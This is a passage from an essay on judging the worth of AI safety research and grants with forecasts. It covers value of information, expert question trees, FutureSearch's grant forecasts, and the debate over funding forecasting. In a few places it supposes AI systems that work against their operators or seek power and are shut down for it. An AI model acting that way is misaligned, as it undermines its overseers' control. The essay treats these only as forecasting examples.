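The invented test for dangerous AI systems shows how this works. The forecast starts at 10%, so the maximum is 0.469 bits. There is a 26% chance of an alarm, which would raise the forecast to 28.5%, an update of 0.193 bits. There is a 74% chance of a pass, which would lower it to 3.5%, an update of 0.044 bits. The value of information is

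0.26 × 0.193 + 0.74 × 0.044 = 0.083 bits,

or about 18% of the maximum. If a funder fixes the payment before the test, the researchers earn the same for an alarm as for a pass and have no reason to hide either one. The funder shouldn't wait and pay for the actual update, because an alarm would then earn more than four times as much as a pass, and the researchers would have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

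The laboratory trials of AI help for novices would also get fairer treatment. A forecaster who puts the risk of an outbreak at 0.3% and sees a 10% chance that the next trial will raise that estimate to 0.7% should expect the trial to remove about 1.1% of their uncertainty. The team would earn that credit whether the result was reassuring or alarming.

### Why a large update isn't enough

An older way to grade evidence is the *evidence ratio*, which statisticians usually call the likelihood ratio or Bayes factor. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The invented test raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, so an alarm has an evidence ratio of nine.

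The evidence ratio measures the effect of one answer after it has arrived, and doesn't account for how likely that answer was or what people would have learned from the other one. One of McCaslin and colleagues' forecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and said that a certain event would raise it to 10%, which is an evidence ratio of about 111. The forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance, so the question had a value of information of 25% of the maximum. If the event had been a hundred times less likely, its evidence ratio would have been the same, but the value of information would have fallen to about 0.2% of the maximum. A funder who ranked studies by evidence ratio would end up paying to look for very strong evidence that almost certainly doesn't exist.

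### When a useful test looks uninformative

Value of information doesn't give researchers credit for reducing risk, so funders can't use it to value a security upgrade or a law. It can also mislead them about research that people act on, for example when forecasters know in advance how the company will respond to an alarm from the invented test.

| Response to an alarm | Risk the test removes | Value of information about catastrophe, as a share of the maximum |
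|---|---|---|
| The company does nothing | none | 18% |
| Its controls halve the risk from a dangerous system | 3.6 points | 7% |
| Its controls make a dangerous system as safe as any other | 6.8 points | 0.2% |

The better people respond to a test's alarm, the less the result helps predict whether a catastrophe will happen, because after a perfect response the system is no more dangerous than one that passed. A funder who ranked tests by the last column would therefore choose the test whose results everybody ignores.

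To avoid this, forecasters can answer a question about the danger itself, such as whether the system would work against its operators. The test removes about half the uncertainty about that, whatever the company does next. The funder still needs a separate estimate of whether anyone will act. Economists define information as valuable only if it could change a decision, so a study that moves everyone from 10% to 12% may be worth nothing if nobody would do anything differently at 12%.

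### What eight forecasters found informative

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether experts could come up with more informative questions than the popular ones on forecasting platforms. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. They then named an event that would greatly raise their estimate, usually one at least 10% likely to happen by 2030. Next they imagined that it had happened and named a later event that would raise the estimate further, and usually a third after that.

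The result is a *conditional tree*, a diagram whose branches show how the probability of the final outcome changes as each event happens or fails to happen. The researchers turned the interviewees' events into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. Eight skilled generalist forecasters, who all put the risk of extinction below 1%, spent about a minute on each. The researchers used these quick answers to help choose 13 questions for closer study, and the forecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each.

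The same forecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten.

| Question | Source | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts think the world's response has barely reduced the danger | interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting, travelling or going online | interviews | 3.55% |
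| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | interviews | 1.68% |
| By mid-2027, OpenAI announces that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence | platforms | 0.28% |
| An AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test before 2030 | platforms | 0.27% |

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = .025). For questions about later decades they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .10). The result isn't surprising, since platforms don't select questions for this purpose, but it is useful to a funder, who might otherwise assume that the questions with the most forecasters are most worth answering.

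Answering even the best question would remove only about a sixteenth of the forecasters' uncertainty, which suggests that no single event would settle the argument about AI risk. The superforecasters also forecast the risk of extinction under all 16 combinations of answers to four top questions. If all four bad events happened, their forecast would be about 11 times as high, and if none did, it would fall to about a third of its current level. A funder could use these forecasts to decide which warning signs to watch.

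### How steady the ratings are

The comparison between the two sets of questions is more reliable than the score of any one question. The forecaster who would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 10% accounts for most of the 3.55% in the table. Without that person's answer, the question would have averaged about 0.5%, which is still higher than every platform question but too low for second place. One forecaster's strong opinion also accounts for much of the 6.34%. None of the differences between individual interview questions was statistically significant.

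The same people also gave very different ratings at different times. For the questions due by 2030, the correlation between forecasters' quick ratings and their careful ones two months later was 0.03, almost none. Every forecaster who gave a quick rating to the question about deep learning revenue rated it worthless, and it later came second in its group. The forecaster with the 25% rating had first given the same question 1.8%. Twenty minutes of thought should change some answers, and the wording of a few questions had changed, but a funder who ranked studies by these ratings could still get a different list a couple of months later.

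Ratings for the later questions were much steadier overall, with a correlation of 0.99, but that figure comes largely from one extreme answer that hardly changed. Correlations for most of the other questions were between 0.1 and 0.4.

The choice of forecasters matters too. Eleven specialists who were worried about AI rated some of the same questions. The most informative one for them was whether the world would still lack a capable AI with good evidence of safety in 2070. They gave it 14.7% of the maximum, while the superforecasters gave it 0.37% and found a "yes" slightly reassuring, perhaps because they thought it would mean that nobody had built advanced AI. These percentages are also on different scales. One per cent of the maximum is about 26 times as much information for someone who puts the risk at 17%, the specialists' average, as for someone who puts it at 0.25%, the superforecasters'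 average.

Attribution is easier than with a before-and-after change in forecasts, because forecasters answer before the result is known and nobody has to separate its effect from that of other news. But a valuable question doesn't always lead to a valuable project. The most informative question in the table resolves after a million people have died, and no researcher can be paid to find out the answer early. A funder needs questions that a study could answer soon, and has to allow for the chance that somebody else would answer them anyway, since a second team running the same test adds much less than the first.

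An applicant could also game the measure by persuading forecasters that a study would greatly change their forecasts. Nobody can immediately check a claim such as "I would go from 0.1% to 10%", and forecasters may not update as they predict. The biosecurity experts' answers about AI matching top virologists may be an example. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether forecasters change their minds as much as they expected once the questions begin to resolve in 2030. A funder could check this sooner with studies that finish within a year, and give less weight to forecasters who overstate how much they would update.

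### Outcomes that someone can check

Forecasts of nearer outcomes avoid the largest problem with forecasts of catastrophe, which is that nobody learns whether they were right. Staff at GiveWell, which recommends grants to global health charities, collected 660 forecasts they had made about grants between 2021 and 2023, such as whether a programme would reach a milestone, and scored the 198 that had resolved (*Making Predictions about Our Grants*, 2024).

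The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated. Events that staff thought unlikely happened slightly more often than predicted, and events they thought likely happened slightly less often. For example, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, and 25% of those events happened. That gap could easily be luck. If the group contained 20 forecasts, which is about the average for ten groups, a true rate of 17% would produce at least five events roughly one time in four.

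GiveWell learned more from the forecasts that it couldn't score on time. In January 2022, its staff gave a 60% chance that, by April 2023, they would estimate a water chlorination programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. In April 2023, they didn't yet have enough new data to update the estimate. GiveWell concluded that both its staff and its grantees tend to be too optimistic about how long things take. A donor to AI safety could learn the same about its own judgement within a few years, without paying any grantee for a forecast.

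In 2025, Geodesic ran markets on nearer-term outcomes, such as papers and upvotes, and planned to use the average of the predicted probabilities to choose projects for a training programme run by the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. The programme was due to start in December 2025, so a project's paper could appear as late as September 2026, and the question of how many citations it would get could stay open until September 2027.

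Averaging the probabilities can favour the wrong project. Some of the bets applied only if a paper appeared, so they measured how good the paper would be, not how likely it was to appear. Suppose project A has a 90% chance of producing a paper, which would then have a 30% chance of acceptance and a 30% chance of reaching ten citations. Project B has a 30% chance of producing a paper, which would then have a 70% chance of each. B has the higher average across the three probabilities (57% against 50%), but A is more likely to end up with an accepted paper (27% against 21%). Geodesic could fix this by multiplying the chances of acceptance and citation by the chance of producing a paper.

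Geodesic also faced a complaint that upvotes would become a target, encouraging people to exploit the forum's rules. It replied that the mentors and students gained nothing extra from upvotes, that it was choosing from only a few ideas, and that it used several measures so that none would matter too much. This defence seems fair for one small experiment but, as Geodesic acknowledged, it would be weaker if many funders chose grants this way.

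### What counts as success

FutureSearch's forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals use a broader outcome, whether an outside body will take a costly action that relies on the project's new work. Passing citations and social media attention didn't count. FutureSearch left out proposals that didn't fit, such as Mox, a community space, and Doom Debates, which tries to raise awareness. A donor who relied on this method would therefore have no forecast for some kinds of work, however useful they were.

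Each proposal also had its own target.

| Proposal | Target | Amount sought | Chance with no donation | Chance with the full amount | Points gained per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 |
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians outside the US back its statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 3.1 |
| PauseAI US | ten members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | 1.8 |
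| Timaeus | two unaffiliated safety groups use its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 |
| Forethought | two official policy documents cite its new research | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 0.3 |

The gains are large enough to measure. If the difference between forecasters' two estimates has a standard deviation of 11 points, about a dozen forecasters could detect a ten-point gain, whereas detecting a gain of one basis point would take millions. The with-and-without question also handles attribution fairly well, because the forecasts account for other funding. Timaeus gains only three points partly because it has had plenty of other funding since its merger.

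The last column still doesn't rank the organisations by value, because their targets differ in difficulty and importance. According to FutureSearch's published reasoning, strict rules for meeting a target often limited the chances more than the quality of the work did. Transluce, which makes tools for evaluating AI systems, needs two AI companies or government institutes to name its tools in official evaluations, although many already use them privately. The AI Futures Project can't count its two best-known reports, because it published them before August 2026. The forecasts partly measure how often an organisation's influence is publicly documented. FutureSearch also warns that its tool spends little effort on warning signs that barely affect the forecast, so a donor would have to look for those separately.

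Forecasts also depend on the facts they start from. ControlAI claims more than 155 supporters in the British and Canadian parliaments, but FutureSearch's tool counted only 120 to 130 who met the rules. A general-purpose AI agent relied on ControlAI's figures and gave it a 55% chance with no donation, compared with the tool's 39%. By FutureSearch's own assessment, its tool has done better than such agents on thousands of other questions, but the agent found helpful evidence that the tool had missed about another proposal.

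### From signatures to catastrophe

Even with a perfect forecast of a nearer outcome, the donor must still judge how that outcome affects the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that reaching 250 parliamentarians would raise the chance of a good AI law by one percentage point, and that the law would lower the risk by one percentage point. A $1 million grant that raises the chance of reaching the target by 31 points would then lower the risk by 0.31 basis points. That is about $3.2 million per basis point, which is less than NunoSempere's bargain price of $5.4 million. If 250 supporters would raise the law's chances by only a tenth of a point, the price is $32 million per basis point and the grant looks poor, even though FutureSearch's forecast is the same.

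GiveWell has less of this problem because researchers can study how clean water affects deaths. There is no such evidence of how a signature or a citation affects the risk of extinction, so someone has to estimate that effect. A panel could estimate once how much a certain law would lower the risk, as in the absolute risk mitigation proposed for policies, and a donor could reuse that estimate for every campaign for the law.

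Conditional trees seem to offer another way to make the link, since they show how extinction forecasts would change after a nearer event, but paying people to prevent that event would be a mistake. One question is whether AI developers will shut down an expensive system because it has sought power. Both groups of forecasters would be more worried if this happened. Paying companies to avoid such shutdowns would give them a reason to keep a dangerous system running or to describe the problem differently. Like the treaty in the earlier example, a shutdown is evidence of danger, and hiding the evidence doesn't reduce the danger.

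Grantees could game adoption and citations too. Friendly organisations could cite one another, and a campaign could collect signatures for a statement too vague to commit anyone to anything. FutureSearch's rules make this harder, for example by not counting adoption by AI Safety Camp's own co-authors. A grantee that helps write its target also has a reason to choose one it has nearly reached. However, a false promise is exposed at its deadline, so it is easier to punish than a persuasive essay about the year 2100. A funder could hold back part of the payment until then.

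### Does forecasting work earn its funding?

People also disagree about whether donors should pay for forecasting at all. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* argues that the field started with a tool and then looked for problems to solve with it. The author accepts that funders were right to try, since a few large successes can justify many failures, but thinks the successes haven't come. Donors to other causes can point to children who didn't die of malaria and hens that no longer live in cages. The author attributes the continued funding to culture, because forecasting is an enjoyable game that makes people feel productive.

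Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that much of the effect on decisions is confidential. He said the Institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised American national security officials, but he couldn't publish the details. His clearest public example comes from the 2022 tournament. Its forecasters expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years, and thought progress on those tests had little to do with their disagreement about risk. He said this helped prompt Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better tests. He compared the Institute with think tanks, whose influence is also hard to trace. He also admitted being underwhelmed by how well experts and superforecasters predicted AI progress.

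The example shows that forecasts changed what a funder did, but not how much better the new tests were. Confidential examples can't persuade a donor who isn't allowed to see them. The essay also warned that people whose jobs depend on forecasting will tend to overrate it, and Rosenberg had disclosed that his does. However, because this work often happens in private, the lack of public evidence is only modest evidence against it.

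Some experienced forecasters took a middle position in the discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. Someone from the Swift Centre, which advises organisations on decisions, agreed that the field had probably received too much money, and thought most of it had gone to platforms and research when it should have gone to helping institutions use forecasts. A superforecaster at the charity Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the field, but doubted that better calibration was worth paying for, because no important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. If so, a change from 10% to 9.99% would not influence anyone either. The superforecaster thought the main benefit of forecasting was that people have to write down clear questions and find out exactly where they disagree.

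Another defence, posted in a LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, is that surveys about AI are mainly meant to let everyone see what others expect and to show over time whose predictions are worth trusting, rather than to guide decisions directly. This is a good reason to keep asking questions that resolve soon, but it gives much less support to forecasts of extinction, which won't reveal who was right.

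The two sides also disagree about how much money goes to forecasting. The essay put the total at close to $100 million, but one commenter estimated that forecasting gets perhaps $10 million a year of the money available for AI and other long-term risks, and only if projects such as METR's are counted. Another commenter reported that Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund had given $15.9 million in 2025 and had since closed. The essay's author expected Coefficient Giving to keep making forecasting grants through its other programmes.

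An economist involved in a platform for predicting research results suggested working out what share of an organisation's spending is influenced by forecasts, and how far they change it. The essayist was sceptical of multiplying a small percentage by a large budget, because people are bad at estimating small percentages. The same objection applies to valuing projects in basis points.

A trial could replace some of this guesswork, and the economist was planning one on how forecasts affect decisions. An AI safety funder could run a small version itself by ranking a batch of applications, reading forecasts for a random half of them, and then ranking them all again. If the forecasts never changed which applications got money, the funder could stop paying for forecasts. If they did, it could also fund a few of the projects it had passed over, and check a few years later whether the projects it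 had moved up the ranking reached more of their targets than those did.
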